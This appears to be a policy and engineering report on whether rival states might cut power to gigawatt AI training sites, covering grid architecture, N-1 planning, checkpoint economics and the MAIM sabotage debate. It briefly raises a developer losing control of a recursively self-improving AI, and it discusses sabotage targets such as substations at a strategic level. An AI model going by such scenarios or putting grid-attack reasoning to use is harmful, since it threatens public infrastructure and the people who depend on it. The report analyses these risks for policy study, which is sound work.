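# Electric grid dependence as a vulnerability of AI data centers

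## How electricity reaches a gigawatt training site

The largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) draw as much electricity as a city, and many of them depend on the public grid. The grid's power plants, high-voltage lines and transformer yards cover whole regions and stand mostly in the open. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI program could attack the data centers or cut off their power. Whether the grid would be the better target depends on how the supply works, how fast engineers can repair it and what the attacker stands to gain. The answer may also differ between the United States, where power is scarce, and China, which builds new supply faster.

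A training site is a data center, or a campus of them, used mainly to train AI models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

### How large the sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of early November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW, or million watts). SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee was second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

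These figures cover only the power for the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 percent at peak, so the New Carlisle campus can probably draw about 1.25 GW. The figures are also for capacity, whereas the San Diego figure is average use. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is far wider than the gap between New Carlisle and Colossus 2, so the estimates are more reliable for the sites' rough scale than for their ranking.

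Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The five largest planned sites on Epoch's list, which it does not claim is complete, are all American, and the publicly known Chinese sites are smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 170 MW in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, with 351 MW planned. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

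### Outside the fence

Many kinds of power plants feed one shared grid, so a training site normally doesn't depend on a plant of its own. However, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that plans for the largest campuses include onsite generation that would run disconnected from the grid.

*Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) describes several kinds of utility in the United States. Some own only the wires, and their customers' power comes from other companies through a regional market. Others own both the wires and the power plants. Cooperatives belong to the customers they serve and often buy their bulk power from a larger cooperative. China's network has a simpler structure. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists one grid under the State Grid Corporation, covering the mainland except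 the south, and another under China Southern Power Grid.

Power travels from the plant over high-voltage transmission lines, which carry it in bulk over long distances. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter because heat loss rises with the square of the current. Ordinary buildings draw power from the lower-voltage local network. An AI data center of more than 100 MW should connect directly to the transmission grid, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), and utilities have no standard voltage for these connections.

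The lines end at a substation, a fenced yard where transformers change the power's voltage and switches redirect it. The heaviest machines there are the large power transformers, which often weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build each one to order, and buyers wait a long time for delivery.

The utility does not always own the substation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid reliability rules for the United States and Canada, calls the place where one electrical system joins another the "point of interconnection." NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) applies the term to data centers as well as power plants. This point is the site's electrical boundary, called "the fence" here, and the last substation may lie on either side of it. Thomas and Matevosyan describe agreements under which the utility, the customer or both build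 the connecting equipment. Under one option, the customer builds the substation and lines to the utility's standards. Charlton argues in *The substation is no longer someone else's problem* that data center operators increasingly buy, build and sometimes run this equipment because they cannot wait for the utility. Charlton heads a company that commissions such installations and has an interest in the trend, but the account fits the contract options Thomas and Matevosyan found.

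Ownership affects who is responsible for protection. Thomas and Matevosyan note that, as of June 2026, data centers did not have to register with NERC, so none of its reliability standards applied even to a 1 GW data center. Eleven of those standards could apply to a 20 MW wind farm. NERC was drafting rules to close that gap.

### Inside the fence

Equipment on the site lowers the voltage in stages. A draft of NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) describes the usual steps. The transmission grid delivers power at more than 100,000 volts, a main transformer lowers this to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts, and smaller transformers near the halls lower it to below 415 volts. Converters in the racks and on the circuit boards then reduce it to less than one volt at the chip.

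The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system with its own electronics, sits between the small transformers and the racks. It takes over without a break when the grid voltage dips or disappears, and can typically power the full load for several minutes, long enough for standby generators to start where the site has them. Some training sites have no such backup for much of their load.

The server racks are the last stop on the electricity's path through the site. *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (Ross and Follum, 2026) puts a present-day AI rack at about 120 kilowatts. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 190 to 230 kilowatts for NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin system. Conversion losses along the way are 2 to 3 percent in site distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack's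 power supply and 8 to 12 percent in the regulators beside the chip. Together, they turn roughly a fifth of the electricity into heat before it can be used for computing.

When a large technology company builds a site for itself, it usually owns everything from the main transformer to the chips. At leased sites, ownership is split. According to NERC, the landlord may own all the power equipment up to and including the UPS while the tenant owns the racks, or the tenant may own the UPS too. The landlord often does not know what the tenant's computers are running.

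The best public guide to the number of machines involved is a generic design from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a site made of repeating 2.5 MW blocks, each with its own transformer, standby generator and batteries, and gives equipment counts for 500 MW of computing load. The table doubles those counts for a gigawatt and derives the number of racks from the power per rack given above.

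| Equipment | Rough number for 1 GW of computing load | Usual owner | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | No fixed number; 1.2 to 1.4 GW from the shared grid | Utilities and generating companies | Outside |
| Transmission lines | Several | Utility | Outside |
| Large power transformers at the grid connection | 8 | Utility or site owner | At the fence, on either side |
| Transformers to site voltage | 40 | Site owner | Inside |
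| Transformers to hall voltage | 400 | Site owner | Inside |
| UPS units | 1,600 | Site owner, sometimes the tenant | Inside |
| Server racks | 4,300 to 8,300 | AI company or cloud company | Inside |

Challa and colleagues meant the design for planners, and real sites differ from it, but its general layout would be hard to avoid. The gigawatt passes through a handful of very large machines near the grid, then through hundreds or thousands of small ones in the halls. When a transformer next to a hall fails, one 2.5 MW block loses power, which is 0.25% of the site. Ross and Follum add that a block can generally switch to another feed.

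### N-1 planning

Grid engineers' basic safeguard against equipment failure is N-1 planning, the rule that a grid with N major components must keep working after losing any one of them.

Planners run a computer model of the network, remove one line or transformer, and check that no remaining line overheats and no voltage strays outside its limits. Then they put the component back and remove the next. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) uses this test to find how large a data center a given grid can take. It keeps the power plants and the data center on the same hourly schedule after each outage as before it, so the grid has to stay within its limits without any adjustment to generation or demand.

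The N-1 rule has stricter forms. Some equipment is always out of service for maintenance, and *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) applies the N-1 test on top of those planned outages. Engineers also study "N-1-1" cases, in which one component fails, operators readjust the system, and then another component fails. *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (2026) analyzes these cases and cites the American planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, which took effect in July 2023.

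Grid planners don't prepare for every combination of failures because there are too many, and accidents rarely cause them. A grid with 10,000 lines and transformers has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million possible pairs and more than 160 billion possible triples. If each component is out of order one hour in a thousand and failures are independent, a given pair is out together one hour in a million. Storms and shared equipment make real failures less independent, but for most accidents it is still sensible not to plan for every combination.

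The one-in-a-million figure assumes that components fail independently, so it doesn't apply when an attacker disables several at once. Such an attack also denies operators the time to readjust between failures that the N-1-1 case allows. A grid can therefore fully meet the N-1 rule and still have no assurance against several deliberate losses at the same time.

An attack would not necessarily collapse the grid. Lines run below their limits for most of the year, which leaves some spare capacity, and N-1 planning limits the damage from an attack that disables only one component. But N-1 planning is meant to keep the grid as a whole running, and operators in serious trouble disconnect some customers to keep power flowing to the rest. A training site is a very large customer, so it could lose power even if the neighboring city does not.

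### Training and inference

The damage an outage does depends on what the computers are doing. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) describe training as tens of thousands of chips working in lockstep on a single computation, so that the whole facility behaves as one load. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, Mughees and colleagues report, and such jobs run for several days to months. When the chips stop to exchange results or save their work, power use can fall to 20 or 25 percent of its peak within seconds, then rise again just as fast.

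Inference is the use of a finished model to answer people's requests. Demand for it rises and falls with users' daily routines, and Bashir and colleagues count hundreds of inference sites, compared with a few dozen for training. More importantly, a training job can pause and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, while operators generally cannot postpone inference requests. People waiting for an answer notice any outage at once.

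Song and colleagues cite estimates that interruptible computing, such as training, is worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as on-demand services. By that measure, losing an hour of training costs little. But a rival state would care about whether a particular model is finished this year or next, which the measure doesn't capture. An hour without power would hardly affect that, while several months without it could matter a great deal.

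When several data centers run one job in lockstep, a fault at one can make power demand drop at all of them, including sites where the voltage never changed. NERC lists this effect as newly identified and says it is not well documented.

Most large sites do more than one kind of work. Epoch AI warns that a data center may not be devoted entirely to one training run, and *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a gigawatt site as a training cluster and an inference cluster sharing a grid connection. Cutting power to such a site would stop both a training run and a public service, and the service's users would notice first.

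A rival state's choice of target therefore depends on whether the equipment outside the fence is easier to disable, harder to replace, and more tempting to attack than the data halls inside it.

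## The strategic argument that the grid is the weak point

The question of whether a rival would cut the power to a training site is part of a wider debate about whether states will sabotage each other's AI programs. Much of that debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

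### The premises

The argument starts from the advantage a state would gain if it alone had superintelligent scientists and engineers. It could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around the nuclear forces that protect its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that no promise of peaceful use would reassure the other side. For example, an American promise would not reassure Russia.

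*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the leading developer to pull ahead quickly through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. The developer could also lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. Either outcome gives other states a reason to act before the project is finished.

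Rival states also have the means to sabotage frontier AI projects, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer in a race would rather spend its time and money on the race than on fixing these weaknesses. A state that makes an open bid for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, and may hold back because of it.

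Because none of these premises is about electricity, a reader could accept them all and still think that chip factories, staff or the data halls were better targets than the grid.

### Power plants on the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the means of sabotage on an escalation ladder, from the mildest hostile acts to open war. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. Overt cyberattacks, which the victim is bound to notice, come next, followed by kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes with weapons. The top rung is broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. The ladder includes power plants and data centers as targets of both overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks, though Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary.

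The ladder includes power supply among the plausible targets but does not rank it above the data center. A power plant is also an odd target if the data center runs on the public grid, because N-1 planning covers the loss of any one plant. A single plant becomes a decisive target mainly where the data center depends on onsite generation.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher who reviewed the MAIM literature in December 2025, discusses the grid more directly. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists tactics ranging from cyberattacks on training runs, through sabotage that no state admits to, up to assassinations, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. It gives damage to grid connections as an example of unadmitted sabotage, near the bottom of the list, and also includes grid infrastructure among the targets of missile strikes. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to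 use the tactics at the top of the list than those at the bottom, so the odds of an attack on the grid depend heavily on whether the attacker could hide it.

### Remote sites without fortifications

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to build large data centers far from cities. They take the idea from nuclear planners, who put missile silos in sparsely populated areas so that a strike on them would spare cities. An attack on a remote training site would kill fewer people and give the victim less reason to respond with war. Delaney lists the same measure for anyone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained American race, and would also keep the sites away from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

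Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against fortifying the sites. They cite the precedent of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses. Each side stayed exposed to retaliation, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the response. By the same reasoning, a rival would take heavy hardening of an AI project as a sign that its owner meant to finish it despite any threats. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that other states could see such hardening as a drastic escalation.

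Remote siting achieves what Hendrycks and colleagues want only if the power supply is separate too. A training site can be 100 miles from the nearest city and still draw power from the grid that supplies the city. A strike on the data halls would confine the damage to the site, while a strike on shared lines or substations could black out homes and hospitals. A state that wanted to give a limited warning, as the ladder supposes, would therefore have good reason to prefer striking the data center, or a power plant that served nothing else.

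### Krejsa's chokepoint

Harry Krejsa of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology argues most strongly that the grid itself is the weak point. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, he calls the American grid "the strategic chokepoint" in the race for AI advantage, because computing power increasingly depends on available electricity. Chinese operatives have already entered the grid's computer systems to prepare for a possible conflict. China has also shown that it is a serious competitor in AI, with products such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models and the Manus agent. Krejsa expects that as Beijing comes to see what is at stake, it will target American energy infrastructure more heavily and accept more risk in its cyber operations.

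Krejsa supports the claim of a Chinese presence in the grid with testimony that Admiral John Aquilino, then head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, gave to Congress in March 2024. The testimony is good evidence of what the US military believed, but an outsider cannot check the intelligence behind it. Krejsa cites an August 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, for the claim that federal cybersecurity oversight reaches only 10 to 20 percent of the electricity system. Krejsa gives no source for the prediction that Beijing will take more risks, but infers it from China's progress in AI.

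Krejsa and Mark Montgomery, a retired US Navy rear admiral, made an earlier version of the case in Real Clear Energy's *AI Power Demand Is Remaking Our Energy Ecosystem* (2025). That article does cite a source for the claim that Beijing has a growing motive to hold the grid at risk. The source is a paper on AI strategy co-authored by Eric Schmidt, evidently the MAIM proposal, published the month before. The chokepoint argument and MAIM are therefore not independent assessments of China's intentions.

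China's progress could also make an attack less likely, because a country that expects to keep up has less need to sabotage the leader. Delaney gives this as one reason to doubt that China would attack. It may trust itself to follow closely behind, by stealing models if necessary. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind in 2025. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, looked at Chinese attitudes in early 2026. He writes that most reports on official thinking found that Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They regarded the competition as gradual, and cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Mazarr adds that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence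 could change this.

Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government could attack because it feared a capability its rival was far from having.

The word "chokepoint" also covers two claims. One is that a shortage of electricity limits how fast a country can expand its computing, and the other is that an enemy could easily cut the supply. Krejsa's point about computing and electricity supports the first claim, and only the cyber intrusions bear directly on the second. Scarce power is not necessarily easy to cut off, but scarcity does make a lost supply harder to replace. A developer that loses a gigawatt where power is scarce will struggle to find another, though this is less of a problem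 in a country that builds supply quickly.

Krejsa also treats the weakness as fixable. The paper is largely a case for newer equipment such as batteries, smart inverters and advanced nuclear plants. Engineers can update this equipment's software against new threats, and the equipment can help the grid isolate a fault before it spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want AI projects to stay vulnerable.

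### The Gladstone site visit

The lowest cost estimate for sabotage comes from Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris describe a data center worth about $2 billion that an attacker could disable for more than six months for $20,000 to $30,000. If this is right, the data center is worth at least 65,000 times what the attack would cost.

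Over a year, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. The figures come from their November 2024 tour of a data center that housed AI computers for a large cloud company. Former special forces operators and intelligence professionals toured it with them. One operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. Harris and Harris asked the data center's security lead how long it would take to get the site running again, and the security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least."

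Both numbers are expert judgments. The operator had experience with such missions and the security lead knew the site, so their opinions carry some weight. But nobody tested either number, and the repair time comes from one spoken reply. Harris and Harris redacted the method and the component at their sources' request, so outsiders cannot check the cost or compare the repair time with known delivery times.

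Because of the redaction, nobody can tie the claim to grid equipment either. Harris and Harris describe the target only as a key component of the data center's infrastructure. As written, their finding is about how vulnerable a data center is, and it gives an attacker no reason to attack the grid instead.

Two details in the same account make the weakness look less permanent. One operator thought simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris concede that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key components, although they think the remaining downtime could still decide a close race.

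They mostly treat energy as a bottleneck. According to specialists they interviewed, new gas plants of several hundred megawatts take five to seven years to set up, but could take just over two if the government cleared the permitting and supply problems. They also report a claim by former counterintelligence and special operations personnel that Chinese entities fund American environmental groups whose lawsuits delay data centers and other critical projects. The money reportedly passes through intermediaries, so the groups generally do not know its source. The people making this claim are anonymous, and it needs better evidence. If the claim is true, though, a rival can delay new power at far less risk than sabotage would carry.

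### Objections: red lines and visibility

Critics of MAIM mostly ask whether threats of sabotage would deter rivals. Early responses came from Peter Wildeford and Delaney; from Mueller, Mazarr and Iskander Rehman in a RAND critique; and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

One complaint is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a developer could keep advancing without any single step being big enough to justify a strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities, and that those abilities can grow considerably after the main training ends.

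Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do offer a red line, a limit that would provoke a response if crossed. Their red line is the intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs builds the next generation with no human researchers involved. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits, and the American power grid is one of their examples. US generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken the grid down.

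This example complicates the argument that the grid is the weak point. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about it, one of the gravest threats a state can make already protects the American grid, and a rival might have more to fear from blacking out a region than from destroying one company's computers. But the absence of an attack is weak evidence for deterrence. A state may have no use for an American blackout in peacetime, or may find one harder to cause than people suppose.

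A state must also be able to tell how far a rival's project has progressed. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could conceal data centers or spread the work across many sites, and that outsiders may misjudge even a project that isn't hidden. MIRI argues that the proposal is circular, because a state is supposed to win the right to inspect a rival's projects by threatening sabotage, but would need the inspections first to know when the threat applied.

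Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say the race to superintelligence causes that poor visibility, with or without MAIM. The sharper disagreement is over how long recursive AI development would take. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that it could run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years.

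A gigawatt campus, its substation and its cooling equipment are easy to find in satellite images, but it is much harder to find out what the computers inside are doing. A rival could therefore locate a data center and its power supply long before it knows whether it has any reason to cut the power.

### Objections: recovery after an attack

Sabotage may only cause delay. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. MIRI adds that if an attacker corrupts the model, the developer can go back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which players acted out an AI race between the United States and China. Each side's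 sabotage slowed the other but had not stopped AI development in any game observed so far, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

In RAND's version of the objection, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against the idea of halting a whole national program, but a weaker one against an attack meant to delay one leading project, because the largest training runs take place at far fewer sites.

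Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not prevent superintelligence, but say it would still be useful because it would force the rival to spend money on protection, push it toward less dangerous methods, and show how seriously other states took the matter. The RAND critics had also argued that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because halting its own program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continued despite repeated warnings would reveal its hostile intentions and give others grounds for stronger action. They do not believe that any state would in practice continue regardless of the consequences, but this is a guess about how leaders would behave in a situation that has never occurred.

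The grid might differ most from other targets in the prospects for recovery. A checkpoint preserves the model, but if grid repairs take a year, the developer must wait or find another site with enough free power and chips. The case for attacking the grid therefore depends on repair times and spare capacity, and the debate over MAIM has included no figures for either.

### Objections: attribution and escalation

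Wildeford and Delaney list weak attribution among the ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Mueller makes a similar point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. It is obvious who launched a large missile strike, but it may not be obvious who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination, and a state cannot punish an attacker without knowing who it is. Harris and Harris want American AI sites to be secure enough that any successful attack would reveal who carried it out, which would make the threat of retaliation credible.

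Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution because it does not depend on retaliation. A developer who fears sabotage has a reason for caution whoever the saboteur may be. This is a fair answer about deterrence through fear, but it fits poorly with their escalation ladder, in which early attacks are meant to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An attacker on the grid will find it hard to send that warning while staying hidden. If a training site loses power and nobody claims responsibility, the developer may blame faulty equipment and carry on.

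The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data center would probably be more dangerous, and China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than order one. The RAND critics expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion because neither could tell when the critical moment had come.

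Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race. They argue that states will fear each other's superintelligence projects with or without a written doctrine, so an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections can only make things safer. Wildeford and Delaney also observed that governments see AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney notes that cyberattacks, at least, are already normal between rival states.

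An attack on shared power would harm bystanders, and this harm is harder to blame on the AI race because it depends on the choice of target. Under an agreed escalation ladder, a government might accept damage to some servers as a limited warning, but it would find it much harder to stay calm while a city had no electricity.

Several of the RAND critics would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure and add redundancy. In this view, the Cold War was stable because neither side could disarm the other, and MAIM reverses that logic by making first strikes a routine part of the system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem,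 as well as ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is direct, but either position would be difficult to apply consistently to electricity. A utility that buys spare transformers to prepare for storms also makes the local training site harder to sabotage. A suspicious rival could not easily tell whether the transformers were meant for storms or for protection against sabotage, and few governments would leave their citizens with a fragile grid to reassure a rival.

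### From motive to probability

Delaney is unusual in this debate for estimating probabilities. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this would happen.

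These are one analyst's judgments, and each covers all means of sabotage together, so the calculation does not distinguish cutting a power line from corrupting a training run. Strategic reasoning can make it plausible that a rival would have a motive and that the power supply is among its possible targets, but it cannot establish how often such attacks would succeed, how long a site would be without power, or which of several reachable targets a government would choose.

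## What outages do to AI sites: engineering and accidental failures

The value of an attack on a site's power depends on how long the computers stop and how much work they lose. Engineers know a good deal about both because ordinary faults often disturb grid power. Accidents have also cut off large amounts of data center load since 2022, and grid operators have published detailed accounts of several.

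### From milliseconds to hours

Most grid disturbances stop short of a blackout. When a transmission line short-circuits, the voltage drops across the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. The voltage then recovers. "Ride-through" is a customer's ability to stay on the grid during such a dip.

When grid voltage dips, a data center can switch to backup power and keep its computers running, but the grid operator sees its demand vanish. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review from January 2025, describes how this happens. Most battery-based UPS systems carry the load during the dip and return it to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Another kind of UPS stores energy in a flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to switch this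 kind back to the grid by hand. Some data centers also count voltage dips, and after several in a short time their controls move the load to backup power until someone intervenes.

If grid power stays off, the standby generators take over from the batteries. Computing continues throughout, according to Savalia (2026) in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. But cooling also needs power, and AI racks give off so much heat that even a brief loss of cooling can force the chips to slow down or shut off (Robb, 2026, *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*), so a site can lose computing time even while its servers have power.

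Generators can carry the load for as long as fuel arrives. They typically burn a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt of load would take about 6 million liters a day, or around 170 tanker trucks. That might be possible for a day or two, but few places could keep it up for months.

Backup equipment sometimes fails too. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that the rapid power swings of AI computing are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected, so an AI site may have less dependable backup than an ordinary data center with the same equipment.

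If the batteries are running low and no generator has started, the operator can still save a last checkpoint, stop the job and switch off the servers. A few minutes of battery power should be enough for this. Without batteries, the chips stop in the middle of a calculation and the run has to resume from its last regular checkpoint.

Restarting takes longer than stopping. Staff have to bring back the cooling, network and storage before the servers, replace any hardware that failed in the shutdown, and load the checkpoint. The grid operator may also limit how fast a large load can return, because a sudden gigawatt of new demand is hard to balance. Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator allows large loads to ramp by 10 MW per minute, and Denmark's allows up to 60 MW per minute. At those rates, the ramp to full power alone would take a gigawatt site 17 to 100 minutes.

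### Microsoft's Atlanta site

Some operators have decided that conventional backup power is not worth buying for AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI data center in Atlanta whose graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI computing, have no onsite generation or uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The site also lacks dual-corded distribution, in which two separate power feeds supply the same equipment.

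Microsoft chose Atlanta for its resilient grid supply and describes the site as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost." 4×9 means power is available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The cheaper standard, 3×9, allows nearly nine hours. At 99.99 percent availability, a 100-day training run would average 14 minutes without power.

Those 14 minutes make the decision easy to understand. In the Argonne design, a gigawatt of computing comes with about 400 standby generators and 1,600 UPS units. An owner would have to buy, test and maintain all of them to protect a training run against a few short interruptions. Microsoft also gives faster time to market as a reason for leaving the equipment out. Its statement covers only the GPUs, so storage and networking may well keep their backup, which would help protect the checkpoints.

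The trade makes the site more dependent on the grid. A dip that another data center's batteries would absorb could interrupt a job in Atlanta. In a two-day regional outage, the GPUs would stop for both days, while a site with generators and fuel could keep running. Maintenance is also a problem for sites with little redundancy. Uptime Institute (2025) warns that a site could spend weeks shut down or at reduced capacity if its owner cannot service the power equipment while the computers run.

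The availability figure is also an average for normal operation. An owner can use it to estimate outages from storms and worn-out parts, but it is little help in estimating those a hostile state might cause. A site without backup is easier to interrupt briefly, but backup matters less in an outage of several months, because diesel generators could hardly run a gigawatt site for that long.

### What an outage costs a training run

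Suppose a developer needs 100 days of computing at a single site to train a model, and the power fails partway through. If the developer waits for the site to recover, the delay is:

delay = work lost since the last checkpoint + length of the outage + restart time

The developer can reduce the work repeated after each interruption by saving more often, but saving also takes time. If a save pauses training for *s* minutes, interruptions come every *m* minutes on average and the developer saves every *t* minutes, then saving takes about *s*/*t* of the time. Repeated work takes about *t*/(2*m*), because an interruption falls on average halfway between two saves. The total time lost is smallest when *t* = √(2*sm*). With one-minute saves and an interruption every eight hours, the best interval is about 31 minutes.

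Most of those interruptions need not involve the grid. Because the chips work in lockstep, one faulty chip can stop all of them. Developers therefore have good reason to save often even if their power never fails.

The table below assumes that the site has no backup power, the developer saves every hour, the power fails just before a save, and the restart takes four hours. These are round numbers for illustration, and real sites will differ.

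| Length of outage | Work lost | Restart | Total delay | Share of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5.2 hours | 0.2% |
| Two days | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2.2 days | 2.2% |
| Six months | 1 hour | 4 hours | 183 days | 183% |

Nearly all of the delay from the ten-minute outage comes from restarting the run and repeating lost work. Even if the restart took two days and a full day's work were lost, the delay would be about three days, which would still be tolerable. The six-month outage delays the run by about half a year, however the developer handles checkpoints.

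Frequent interruptions waste more time than their length suggests. A site that lost power for ten minutes every day would lose 5.2 hours out of every 24, and the 100-day run would take about 127 days. A developer with such an unreliable supply would quickly buy batteries.

The model normally survives an outage because disks keep their contents without power. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary hard drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it also holds data that the training process needs, but a developer can still copy it to another city.

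Uptime Institute is more pessimistic. It warns that if an entire site goes down, the model can be lost and training may have to start over. This could happen if the latest checkpoints were only in the servers' working memory, or if the event that cut the power also destroyed the only storage. A failure on day 90 would then erase 90 days of training, and the outage and restart would add to the delay. Keeping a recent copy elsewhere prevents this and costs very little compared with three months of computing on a gigawatt site.

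If a recent copy survives, an outage would have to last weeks or months to delay the run much, and a site with another source of power might avoid even that delay.

### The Heathrow substation fire

A site can have another power supply and still be unable to switch to it quickly. This happened at London's Heathrow Airport after a transformer caught fire at a substation supplying it late on March 20, 2025. The airport closed for most of the following day, and airlines canceled more than a thousand flights. Britain's National Energy System Operator concluded that moisture inside a transformer component most likely started the fire. The substation's owner had detected raised moisture in 2018 but had not dealt with it.

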